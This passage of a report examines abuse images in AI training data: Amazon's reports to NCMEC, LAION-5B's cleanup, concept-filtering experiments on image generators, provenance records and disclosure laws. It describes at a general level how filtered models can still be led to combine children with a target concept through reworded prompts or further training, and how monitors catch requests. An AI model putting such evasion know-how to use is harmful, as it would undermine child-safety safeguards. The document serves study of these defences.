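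#### Why NCMEC could not use the reports

NCMEC's main complaint was the lack of detail in Amazon's reports, since it learned about the false positives only in January 2026. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting system, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no information about where the material had come from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Without that, NCMEC couldn't trace the source or ask a website to remove the picture, and police had nothing to investigate. According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file or its hash.

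The law did not require Amazon to provide more. Grassley (2026) quotes NCMEC's statement that the law does not specify what information a company must put in a report. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon defends itself by saying it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be usable, because the data came from third parties. It also says it set up a separate channel to keep these reports apart from its better ones.

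This defence is only partly convincing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* reports that NCMEC told Congress an Amazon representative had described the systems as intentionally designed not to collect or keep information about the content. If so, the missing information resulted at least partly from Amazon's own design. In April, Amazon was able to give NCMEC web addresses for some of the confirmed images after all. McNulty said that the other companies reporting material from their AI work had sent far fewer reports but had included details that the police could use.

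The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked both for AI-generated images and for real photographs found in training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, and newspapers described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn points out that 380,000 of the reports (78%) came from Amazon, which says none of them concerned AI-generated material.

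The mistake has been hard to correct. A July 2026 paper by Kale and colleagues still gives a figure of more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for that period. NCMEC's breakdown for all of 2025 lists just over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM, out of 1.5 million connected with generative AI. Some of the other categories probably include such images too, among them 133,000 reports that were too vague to classify. But the total is a poor measure of how many abuse images people are making with AI.

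#### What Amazon changed

By the time of its April letter, Amazon had retracted the false reports and given NCMEC the web addresses of confirmed images where it had them. It had also added filters that it said would substantially reduce false positives, and promised more detail in future reports.

In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before reporting them, and that its reports include the source address, the file and the file's name. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* attributes these changes to the senator's inquiry, although Amazon had already begun to improve its scanning and reporting when it replied to his letter two weeks after receiving it. NCMEC can use the source address to try to get the picture taken off the website, so that fewer people see it and other developers'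 crawlers don't collect it.

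## Cleaning a dataset and what that changes in the model

Amazon scanned its pictures before training on them, so it could delete every match, but LAION had to clean a dataset that developers had already downloaded and used. LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023 (LAION, 2023). After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it acknowledged that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of the abuse data. It published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

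### Matching hashes and filtering by score

The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection gave LAION 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and of the web addresses where they had appeared. LAION compared these with the hashes it had computed for its own entries in early 2023. Thiel also sent 3,114 hashes from the Stanford study.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
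|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

LAION removed the 2,236 links, then made two versions of the dataset by filtering the rest with its automatic scores for sexual content. For the "research" version, it removed entries that scored above 0.95 if their captions also contained suspicious words taken from child-protection organisations' recommendations. That removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset. For the "research-safe" version, it removed all entries that scored above 0.45, which brought the total removed to about 176 million, or 3%.

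LAION says it chose 0.95 because nearly all the matches scored above 0.99 and none scored below 0.95. But according to its own log, 92 suspected pictures from Thiel did score lower. The hashes may have caught those 92, but they can't catch a low-scoring picture that nobody has seen before. The research version also keeps high-scoring pictures with innocuous captions.

Anyone with an old copy of LAION-5B can compare it with the new list and delete whatever is missing from the new one. The new list leaves out about 29,000 entries for every known illegal link, so the comparison doesn't reveal which of them are illegal.

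### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential abuse images that the two organisations knew about in July 2024. But their lists produced at most 1,129 + 18 = 1,147 matches, and fewer if any link was on both. The rest came only from Thiel:

links found only through Thiel's list ≥ 2,236 − 1,147 = 1,089

Without Thiel's hashes, LAION would have found about half as many links, and by the same reasoning it could have called 1,147 the upper bound.

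The two organisations' lists missed so many partly because LAION matched only exact hashes, while Thiel had also searched for altered copies and new material. Thiel's list was incomplete too, since 522 of the 2,236 links came only from the organisations.

At most 625 links were therefore on both sides. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from a similar overlap, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Applied here, the method gives:

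estimated total = 1,714 × 1,147 ÷ 625 ≈ 3,100

This is only a rough figure. The method assumes the two searches were independent, but both relied partly on pictures already known to hotlines, which tends to increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Neither search was likely to find a new abuse image with a low score, so the estimate largely leaves out such images.

At least 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing in LAION's records. LAION had computed its hashes months before the Stanford study, and some websites may have re-saved their pictures since then, which would change the hash. Some of the unmatched pictures may not have been abusive, since outside organisations had confirmed only 1,008 of Stanford's suspected items. But any that were abusive could still be in Re-LAION-5B, unless the score filters happened to remove them.

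LAION replies that 1,228 of the 2,236 links were very likely dead, because the Stanford team had confirmed only 1,008 working links using the same Canadian information. That doesn't follow, because the Stanford team checked only part of the dataset and may never have tried some of the 1,228.

LAION can fairly claim to have removed every link that matched the lists it had in mid-2024. That was a considerable improvement, and Thiel praised it, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But the original dataset may have contained abuse material that wasn't on those lists.

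LAION also complains that it learned of the Stanford findings from Bloomberg, only a day before publication. Security researchers usually tell an organisation about a flaw privately, so that it can fix the problem before others exploit it. LAION says Stanford had known about the links for weeks or even months, during which people could still download them. The complaint is reasonable, since LAION withdrew the dataset promptly once it knew. Earlier notice would have made less difference to the copies people already had.

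### Old copies and trained models

LAION asked everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete or clean it, but couldn't force them to. While preparing the case study *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), staff at the charity Thorn found what appeared to be the original dataset still available on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled access after they reported it, but nobody can count the copies on private computers.

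Cleaning the dataset also does not change a model that has already trained on it. To be certain of removing the influence of abuse images, a developer would have to retrain the model from scratch on clean data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, call this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. Unlearning costs less, but current methods can only make it likely that the influence is gone, and carefully chosen prompts can sometimes bring the unwanted concept back.

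The other option is to stop distributing the model. In December 2023, Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those without safeguards that people often used to make abuse images. The main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on data from LAION-5B and released by Runway in October 2022.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an essay by two AI safety experts, reports that it was downloaded more than 6 million times in one month, more than any other image generator on the platform. Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. One of the experts had asked Runway about the model a few days earlier. Runway told reporters it was retiring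 research models it no longer maintained, and Hugging Face said it hadn't made the decision.

The removal made the model less convenient to get, but it didn't affect existing downloads. Other platforms, including one that had signed the industry's child-safety pledges, continued to offer the model or versions derived from it. Thorn argues that properly cleaning the original training data would probably have had a limited effect, because offenders mostly used versions that hobbyists had trained further.

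Thorn's argument for withdrawing the model depends only partly on what it can generate. Training on abuse images slightly changes a model's weights, and those weights affect even its harmless pictures. A survivor can reasonably object to that use of images of her abuse, even if no test could detect their effect on an output.

### What the companies promised

In April 2024, ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, agreed to principles developed with Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) calls on developers to remove and report any abuse images in their training data, and to address the risk of training one model on both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content.

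A developer could "address the risk" by removing images of children, removing sexual content, or training separate models. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* is more specific and promises to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content.

A year later, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collected the companies' accounts of what they had done. Google reported using hash matching and classifiers. Meta said it filters every dataset except those that people have fully reviewed and those from platforms with adequate safeguards. OpenAI said only that it takes steps to remove abuse images and other harmful content, and that it reduces its processing of personal data.

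These accounts describe removing abuse images, but not separating images of children from sexual content. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, did describe doing this. It reported about 95% accuracy for its sexual-content detector and said its age estimators were less accurate. Mistral removes all nudity, and Anthropic had begun filtering sexual images from its web data, although neither offered its own image generator at the time.

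Thorn did not audit any of these accounts. Portnoff and Simpson also point out that a nudity filter can miss exploitative pictures because some show clothed children, and that abuse images may look different from commercial pornography. A company can therefore report that it has filtered its entire dataset without knowing how much abusive material remains.

### Finding the children in a dataset

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), by Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, tests whether removing pictures of children from the training data would stop a model from combining children with sexual content. They chose to filter children because "sexually explicit" is harder to define. Removing every picture of a child would also remove every abuse image.

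They first tested more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children. Some searched the captions for words such as "toddler", some estimated people's ages from their faces, and others asked a general AI model whether a picture showed a child. Searching captions for strings of letters caused some mistakes, such as a search for "brat" flagging every caption that contains the word "celebration".

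On 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned images, the best method found 93.9% of those with children. It combined a long list of words with an AI model that used both the picture and its caption. But it also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without children, so only about a third of the pictures it flagged showed a child. More selective methods wrongly flagged fewer pictures but missed more of those with children.

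The best method misses 6% of the pictures of children, which matters in a very large dataset. If 7% of two billion pictures show children, the same share as in CC3M, the method would leave more than 8 million of them in the dataset. Checking them all would also take one processor over ten years, although a large company could divide the work among many processors.

### Training with and without the filter

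Cretu and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on CC3M and on LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures that contain faces. For each collection, they trained one model on everything and another on what remained after filtering. Both models had the same Stable Diffusion 1 design, starting weights and training settings, so differences between them should mostly reflect the filter.

The researchers couldn't lawfully or ethically try to generate abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, with the glasses representing the sexual content. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and how old they look. Recruits who weren't told that the study was about AI rated how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

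To measure difficulty, the researchers calculated how many requests someone would need to make. If each request succeeds with probability r, then:

chance of at least one success in n requests = 1 − (1 − r)^n

They reported the smallest n that brings this chance to 95%.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of all pictures removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
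| Estimated pictures of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Requests needed after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |

The filter did lower raters' confidence that the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses, by about two points on a seven-point scale. The children in the successful pictures also looked seven or eight years older. But 12 requests are still very few. They mean that more than one request in five worked, and the researchers reduced the number of requests to nine on CC3M and seven on LAION-Face by automatically improving the wording.

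This result is the relevant one for a closed model, which people can use only through the company's service. The filter makes misuse harder, but a determined person could easily make a dozen requests. A fifteen-year-old is also still a child, so the change in apparent age wouldn't make an abusive picture legal.

### When people have the weights

Anyone can continue training an open model because its developer publishes the weights. When Cretu and colleagues trained the filtered models further on a modest number of ordinary pictures of children, most of the filter's effect disappeared. On LAION-Face, the filtered model took no more requests than the unfiltered one, and on CC3M it took only one more. The children still looked about three years older.

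They also adapted the models to generate particular children, using three child actors who became famous after the datasets were made. For ethical reasons, five members of the research team rated these pictures themselves. They found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. The test used only ten pictures of each child from each model, so it could have missed a modest effect. Filtering was unlikely to help much here anyway, because the person adapting the model supplies the missing pictures.

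The filter may have failed only because it left some images of children in the dataset. To test the equivalent of a perfect filter, the researchers tried to generate Sprigatito, a green cartoon cat, with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model could not have seen Sprigatito, because Nintendo's Pokémon games introduced it after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of it, 87 out of 100 outputs showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

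The character's name contains *gatito*, Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped the model. The researchers scrambled the name and, with some extra training, got almost the same result, 85 out of 100. The model's training data still included plenty of cats and cartoons, so this doesn't show that further training can introduce any concept at all. But children also look much like the adults who remain in a filtered dataset, so the comparison seems fair.

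### Side effects

About three-quarters of the images the filter removed from CC3M contained no children. Even a perfect filter would remove some images of things that often appear with children, such as toys and classrooms. Cretu and colleagues therefore prompted the models for images of a playground, a woman and a mother.

The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in LAION-Face has a face, and most faces in playgrounds belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. The CC3M model didn't have this problem, probably because more than half of its pictures have no people in them. Mothers looked older in the filtered models' pictures, and the LAION-Face model more often drew women as paintings or other artwork.

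A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others. For example, the CC3M model generated fewer playgrounds. A standard measure of image quality showed hardly any significant changes, so a developer who checks only that measure could conclude that the filter did no harm.

### What glasses can't show

The comparison with glasses has limits. The generated pictures show faces and clothed people, whereas abuse images may show neither. Sexual content is also more complicated than a pair of glasses, so it might be harder for a model to combine with a child. Some of the children whom the filter missed were presumably wearing glasses, so the training data already included the combination that the models were supposed to produce without examples.

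These differences suggest that the experiment may underestimate how much filtering helps, but there are also reasons to think it may overestimate it. A larger dataset would leave more pictures of children after the same filter. The models were also small by commercial standards, and Cretu and colleagues expect better models to combine concepts more easily. They acknowledge that they can't check how well their substitute represents abuse images, because generating those would be illegal.

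Kale and colleagues reached a similar result with another harmless pair. They trained models on separate pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses, and the models could then draw blond people in glasses without having seen one. But the models could do this reliably only when the number of training pictures was above some threshold.

If the same is true of children and sexual content, a sufficiently thorough filter could keep the model from combining them, at least until someone trains the model further. Nobody knows how thorough the filter would have to be. A detector that found 99.9% of the children in the dataset of two billion pictures would still leave 140,000, about 14 times as many as remained in CC3M, where the filter failed. They would make up a much smaller share of the training data, though, and it isn't clear whether the number or the share matters more. Kale and colleagues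 list this among the field's open problems.

### What filtering can still achieve

Thorn disagrees with Cretu and colleagues less than their conclusions might suggest. Thorn calls removing abuse images necessary but "certainly not sufficient on its own". Cretu and colleagues show that one version of the further step, removing ordinary pictures of children, gives limited protection to closed models and no lasting protection to open ones. They didn't test removing adult sexual content, which some companies have chosen instead.

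That approach has had mixed results. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures with high scores for sexual content, but other researchers still got the model to produce explicit images. In an earlier experiment that Cretu and colleagues describe, researchers filtered out all pictures of people, and prompts could no longer get the model to produce any. This suggests that thorough enough filtering can stop prompts from producing the unwanted content, but few customers would want an image generator that can't produce people.

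*Pristine Models* (October 2026) proposes a way to avoid discarding so much data. The developer trains a model on safe and unsafe pictures together, steers what it learns from the unsafe ones into a separate part, and then removes that part. In tests on two public collections, the method suppressed the chosen concepts while keeping much of the benefit of the full data. A developer might use it for adult sexual content, but not for CSAM, which developers generally can't lawfully train on. People with the remaining weights could also presumably try to teach the model the missing content again.

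For a closed model, even a partial filter can make other safeguards more useful, because each extra request someone has to make gives the company another chance to notice. Suppose a monitor catches one abusive request in five. Someone who needs three requests would go unnoticed about half the time, while someone who needs 12 would go unnoticed only about 7% of the time (0.8^12). The real advantage would be smaller, since people can use several accounts and the monitor may keep missing the same kind of request. Cretu and colleagues tested the filter alone and recommend studying it together with other safeguards.

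For an open model, the stronger reasons to filter concern the people in the pictures. If a developer removes a survivor's images before training, the model can't memorise them, and the developer doesn't make further use of her abuse. Both benefits remain even if someone later trains the model to produce abuse images of other children.

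## Using provenance records

A developer can show that it removed a survivor's images before training only if it recorded what it collected, what it deleted and what each model then trained on. These notes form a provenance record, which shows where data or a model came from and what people did to it. With a good record, an investigator could look up much of the history that the search and attribution methods described so far try to reconstruct.

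### One photograph, from web page to adapter

Suppose the woman in Northumberland put her photograph of the Bedlington on her blog in 2021, and everyone who handled it afterwards kept notes. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for her photograph | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The blog page and the link to the image file | Where did the picture come from, and who could take it down? |
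| Time of collection | 14 March 2021 | Was her picture at that address when the crawler visited? |
| File hash | Fingerprint of the downloaded file | Is the picture there now the same one? |
| Licence or consent | Non-commercial use only | Did she allow this use? |
| Filters applied | Passed the caption, nudity and beauty filters | Did the picture get as far as training? |
| Dataset version | Version 2, after removal of duplicates | Which edition of the list included it? |
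| Training run | The run that produced version 1.4 of the model | Did this model train on it? |
| Later adapters | A terrier adapter, made from version 1.4 | Did anyone add further pictures afterwards? |

An investigator would usually read this table from the bottom up. The generated dog image leads to the adapter, the adapter to version 1.4 of the model, and that version to a training run, a dataset and finally a blog. A single missing field can end the search. If the picture at the blog's address has changed, a record without a hash leads to a photograph that the model was never trained on.

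Some fields in a provenance record are easier to recover than others. An investigator can ask the woman what licence she chose, and the Internet Archive may have a dated copy of her blog. But if the developer didn't log the training run, no outsider can reconstruct it, and the rest of the record shows only that her photograph was in a dataset. LAION-5B's published table has no collection date, licence or training run, and LAION computed hashes of the files only later.

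Even a complete provenance record shows only that a picture was in the training data, not that it influenced the generated image. But the record makes a retraining test easier to design, because the developer can use it to find every copy of the picture, or everything from one website.

### Datasheets, model cards and audits

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's makers answer a standard set of questions, such as how they collected the data and what others may do with it. A data card gives similar information more briefly, and a model card gives similar information about a model. The makers write these documents themselves, and usually nobody checks their claims. The documents also describe a collection as a whole, so a reader might learn which filters the makers used but not what happened to a particular photograph.

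*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit in which annotators, guided by legal and AI experts, traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections. They reported that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of the licences and had error rates above 50%. The experts chose these datasets because many people used them, and the records for obscure datasets could easily be worse. Image collections are also harder to document, because each picture from the web may have its own terms, and a licence for a list of images doesn't settle how the images themselves may be used.

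Documentation for models has similar gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool that turns a model's page into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into the model. About 73% of the models had a licence, but only 39% named a training dataset, and just 211 models had a description with any real content.

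All of these records scored 100% for their required fields. Those fields include the format version and a serial number, so a record can get a full score without containing anything about training data.

### Signed credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records, called Content Credentials, to image files. When a camera or program that uses the standard saves a picture, it records facts such as the date, the tool and any edits. It adds a hash of the picture and signs the record with a digital certificate. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the picture hasn't changed since the certificate's holder signed it.

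Checking the signature on a provenance record doesn't establish that the record is true. A signer can enter a false statement, and a camera that works properly can photograph a screen showing a fake image.

According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, the credentials on its generated images may include the AI system and its version, the model, the date, and an identifier for each use, but training data isn't listed. An investigator with this information would not have to guess the model from faint traces in the pixels, and the identifier might help Adobe find the request in its logs.

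A credential could also help if it were attached to the original photograph. The woman's camera could sign the image, and she could add a statement about whether companies may train on it. But every website and program that handled the file would have to preserve that statement. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists metadata stripping and forgery among the standard's technical hurdles. Because metadata can be stripped, a missing credential doesn't show that a picture is fake or that its maker consented to training.

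C2PA (2026) announced in February that thousands of companies and organisations implement its standard or contribute to it, but credentials are still very rare on the web. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that in a July 2026 crawl of mostly news sites, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had credentials. Four of the 15 were on the website of IPTC itself, a standards body for the news media. Thirteen of the 15 passed validation. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one had been altered after signing, which typically happens when a website recompresses an image.

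Phone and camera makers have been slow to add provenance records. After two weeks of testing, the photography site PetaPixel judged the C2PA system mostly useless because companies had introduced it so unevenly (*Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, 2025). Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached credentials only to pictures with AI edits, so ordinary snapshots, which are mostly what crawlers collect, had none.

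### Where an adapter came from

Hugging Face had about 3.27 million models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026). Many of them derive from other models, and uploaders can name the base model in a tag on the model's page or in a configuration file. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that some uploaders name it only in the tag and others only in the configuration file, so anyone who reconstructs a family tree has to read both. The researchers saw no contradictions where a model had both entries, but this is only partly reassuring because the same person normally supplies them.

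*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found a much worse result when it checked 80 language-model adapters from Hugging Face, 40 for each of two families of base models. Only six passed. Of the adapters that would load, 66% belonged to a different base model from the one the researchers had specified.

This result is better evidence that an adapter's name is a poor guide to its parent model than that most uploaders give false information. The researchers found the adapters by searching for model names, and a search for one model can return adapters for related models.

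*Spanner* estimates how closely two models are related from their weights rather than their names or tags, so a false tag doesn't affect the result. But it was designed for language models, and even a perfect version for image generators would lead to the base model, not to the photographs used to train the adapter. People who trade abusive adapters on private forums have no reason to document those photographs, so the only record of them may be the captions and file names that sometimes remain in the adapter file.

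### The European summary

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it began. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent experts, but it won't audit the training content itself.

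Providers have to fill in a standard form. They give the amount of data in very broad ranges and list the large public datasets, any private data they bought or licensed, the names of their crawlers, and the main websites the crawlers visited. The form also has sections on user data, AI-generated data and the removal of illegal content, but it has no field for individual images.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, companies that adapt someone else's model need only describe the data they added and cite the base model. Getty Images (2026) does this for its image generator, naming Bria's FIBO Lite as the base and linking to Bria's own summary. If the base model is older, there may be no summary to link to, since its provider may not have to publish one until August 2027.

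Most large companies were slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three work, has kept counting. By December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but for which the lab could find no summary, including several versions of the image generator FLUX.2. The lab also cites reporting by Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

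### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers publicly available generative AI systems, including free ones, that were released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must address 12 topics on their websites. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work, but not a list of individual works.

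California's law has no exemption for small developers or open models, and further training can count as a substantial change. On a plain reading, it could therefore apply to a hobbyist who publishes an adapter, though the state seems unlikely to pursue many such cases.

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it compels the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. California replies that it wants only factual, high-level descriptions. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and an appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

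### Could anyone find a photograph this way?

The published summaries for image generators differ considerably. The grades below are the AI Accountability Lab's scores for transparency, meaning how fully and clearly the provider filled in the European form, and usefulness, meaning whether the summary would help people exercise their rights.

| Model | Public datasets named | Websites named | Transparency | Usefulness |
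|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | OpenImages v7 | Flickr.com | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | Egocentric-100K, as an example | None | B | C |
| Midjourney | None | None | D | D+ |

Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) comes closest to being useful for a trace. It names OpenImages, a public collection, so the woman could check whether her photograph is in it. If she had put the picture on Flickr and given up her rights to it, she would also have reason to suspect that Adobe had used it. But OpenImages has about 9 million pictures, and Adobe trained this version of Firefly on more than a billion. For nearly all of those billion, the summary gives only a type of source.

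Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is far less specific. Asked for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, the company answered ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". The woman's blog has a .com address, so this answer covers it as a possible source, but it also covers much of the rest of the web. In the part of the form for crawler names, Midjourney cites confidential deals.

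Midjourney says its crawlers respect robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers may collect, but its summary doesn't name them. Without the name, a website owner can't single out Midjourney's crawlers, and blocking every crawler would also remove the site from search engines. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found the same omission in other companies' summaries. Many providers also name Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody can work out which web pages they used.

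High grades don't mean that a model's images are traceable. FLUX.3 scores 100% on public datasets for both transparency and usefulness in AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. Yet Black Forest Labs' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists only "N/a" under large public datasets. The form defines a dataset as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. If no public image dataset exceeded 3%, Black Forest Labs must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets at 3% each would make up only 99%. The company can leave out nearly all of their names and still fill in the form correctly.

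The summaries are better for ruling sources out. Blankvoort and colleagues report that Bria says it trained its 3.2 model only on licensed data. If that is true, and neither the woman nor anyone with a copy of her picture licensed it, Bria didn't train that model on it. Black Forest Labs' statement that it used no crawlers helps her less, because the company also acquired data from third parties, and they may have crawled her blog.

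The California disclosures contain even less. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) mentions "billions of images, text, and audiovisual content" and divides the sources into public data, data from third parties and users, and data the company made itself. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) is three short paragraphs long and names no dataset.

From a summary, the woman can learn which kinds of source a company used and sometimes find a dataset to search, but she couldn't use this information to trace a photograph to a training run. The company may still have disclosed everything required, since neither law requires a record of each picture.

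### Open and closed datasets

Publishing LAION-5B and CommonPool let outsiders audit them, but it also let anyone follow the same links to harmful pictures. Keeping a dataset private hides those links, but then only the developer can audit it, and others may learn little from what it finds. Amazon's reports to NCMEC, for example, omitted the images' origins. Publishing a model's weights doesn't let outsiders audit its training data either. Approved users can download FLUX.2-dev, but the European Open Source AI Index found no list of its data sources.

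xAI argues that even a partial list of training data sources could show rivals what to collect. This is a fair objection to publishing full details of a training set, but a much weaker reason for refusing to tell a photographer whether a particular picture is in it.

A developer could let people submit a picture, compare it with the hashes and embeddings in its own records, and tell them whether that picture is in its training data without revealing anything else. Child-protection hotlines could do the same with their hash lists. Few companies are likely to offer such a service unless a law requires it, because each match a company confirms might invite a lawsuit. People would also have to trust the answers.

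Signed training records could make the answers easier to trust. Erfan and colleagues describe several systems that create them, including AIBoMGen, which records hashes of the datasets and signs the result while a model trains. If a court later asked for the training data, an independent examiner could check that the developer had handed over the same files and not a cleaned copy. The examiner could then search those files for the woman's photograph or for known abuse images without putting the list online. This works only for models whose developers kept such a record from the start, and a matching hash doesn't show whether the addresses and licences in the files were correct when someone entered them.

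## Deciding who is responsible

If an examiner finds the photograph of the Bedlington on the beach in a developer's signed training record, the developer almost certainly trained on it. But to conclude that the developer owes her anything, the woman in Northumberland needs further premises, mostly about what people did and knew rather than how a picture affected a model.

### From influence to answerability

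The argument that someone is answerable for a harmful image usually has four premises:

1. They did something that contributed to the image.
2. They knew that this kind of harm was likely, or would have known if they had taken reasonable care.
3. They had enough control to prevent the harm or make it less likely.
4. They had a duty to the person harmed to use that control.

Some claims need fewer premises. In many countries, copying a protected photograph without permission infringes copyright even if the copier didn't know anyone owned it. Possessing abuse images can be a crime whether or not they influenced a model. But the full list is useful for seeing what each kind of evidence can establish.

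| Premise | Evidence that can support it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | A near-copy, a retraining test, an adapter file | What the people involved knew |
| Knowledge or negligence | Complaints, emails, dated audits, published warnings | Whether the material affected the output |
| Control | Training records, tests of filters, a service's logs | Whether anyone had to use that control |
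| Duty | Statutes, contracts, licences, earlier rulings | What actually happened |

Attribution methods provide direct evidence only about contribution, and that evidence is incomplete. They estimate how much a training picture contributed to a generated image, but showing that a person or company contributed also requires evidence of what they did. If pictures from LAION rank highest, for example, somebody still has to show who chose to train the model on them.

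An audit can help show negligence. PixelProse ran a hash check on its images from CommonPool, so a developer who trained on the same images without running one would struggle to argue that checking was impractical. The date of training also matters, because the Stanford findings were available to a developer who trained on an old copy of LAION-5B in 2024 but not to one who trained on it in 2022.

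The developer of an open model has less control over it after release. Before release, the developer can filter the training data, test the model or decide not to publish it. After publishing the weights, it can ask platforms to stop offering them, as Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows, but it can't delete the copies on private computers. Arguments about the developer's responsibility should therefore focus on what it could have done before release.

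Experiments cannot establish what obligations someone has. For example, two developers might train identical models on the same pictures but have different obligations because one bought a licence or works in a different country.

### When no single picture was necessary

Lawyers usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Leave-one-out retraining applies the same test to a training image.

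The but-for test fails when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so the test leads to the absurd conclusion that neither fire caused the damage.

Image generators have this problem on a much larger scale, because other training pictures can usually replace the one removed. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 photographs of Bedlingtons and a model needs any 1,000 of them to learn the breed. Removing the woman's photograph leaves 4,999, so the model still draws Bedlingtons. The same is true of every other photograph, so none of them was a cause under the but-for test.

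One alternative counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set that was sufficient for the result. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré outlined this idea in 1959, and Richard Wright later developed it into what lawyers call the NESS test. The woman's photograph counts as a cause under this test because it and 999 others are together enough to produce the result, but would not be enough without hers.

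This avoids the absurd result, but the other 4,999 photographs qualify in the same way, including any blurred thumbnails that helped the model learn the breed. The test therefore can't single out her photograph. Applying it also requires knowing which sets are sufficient, and a real model has no sharp threshold at 1,000 pictures, because its Bedlingtons improve gradually as it trains on more of them. Finding the sufficient sets would take many training runs.

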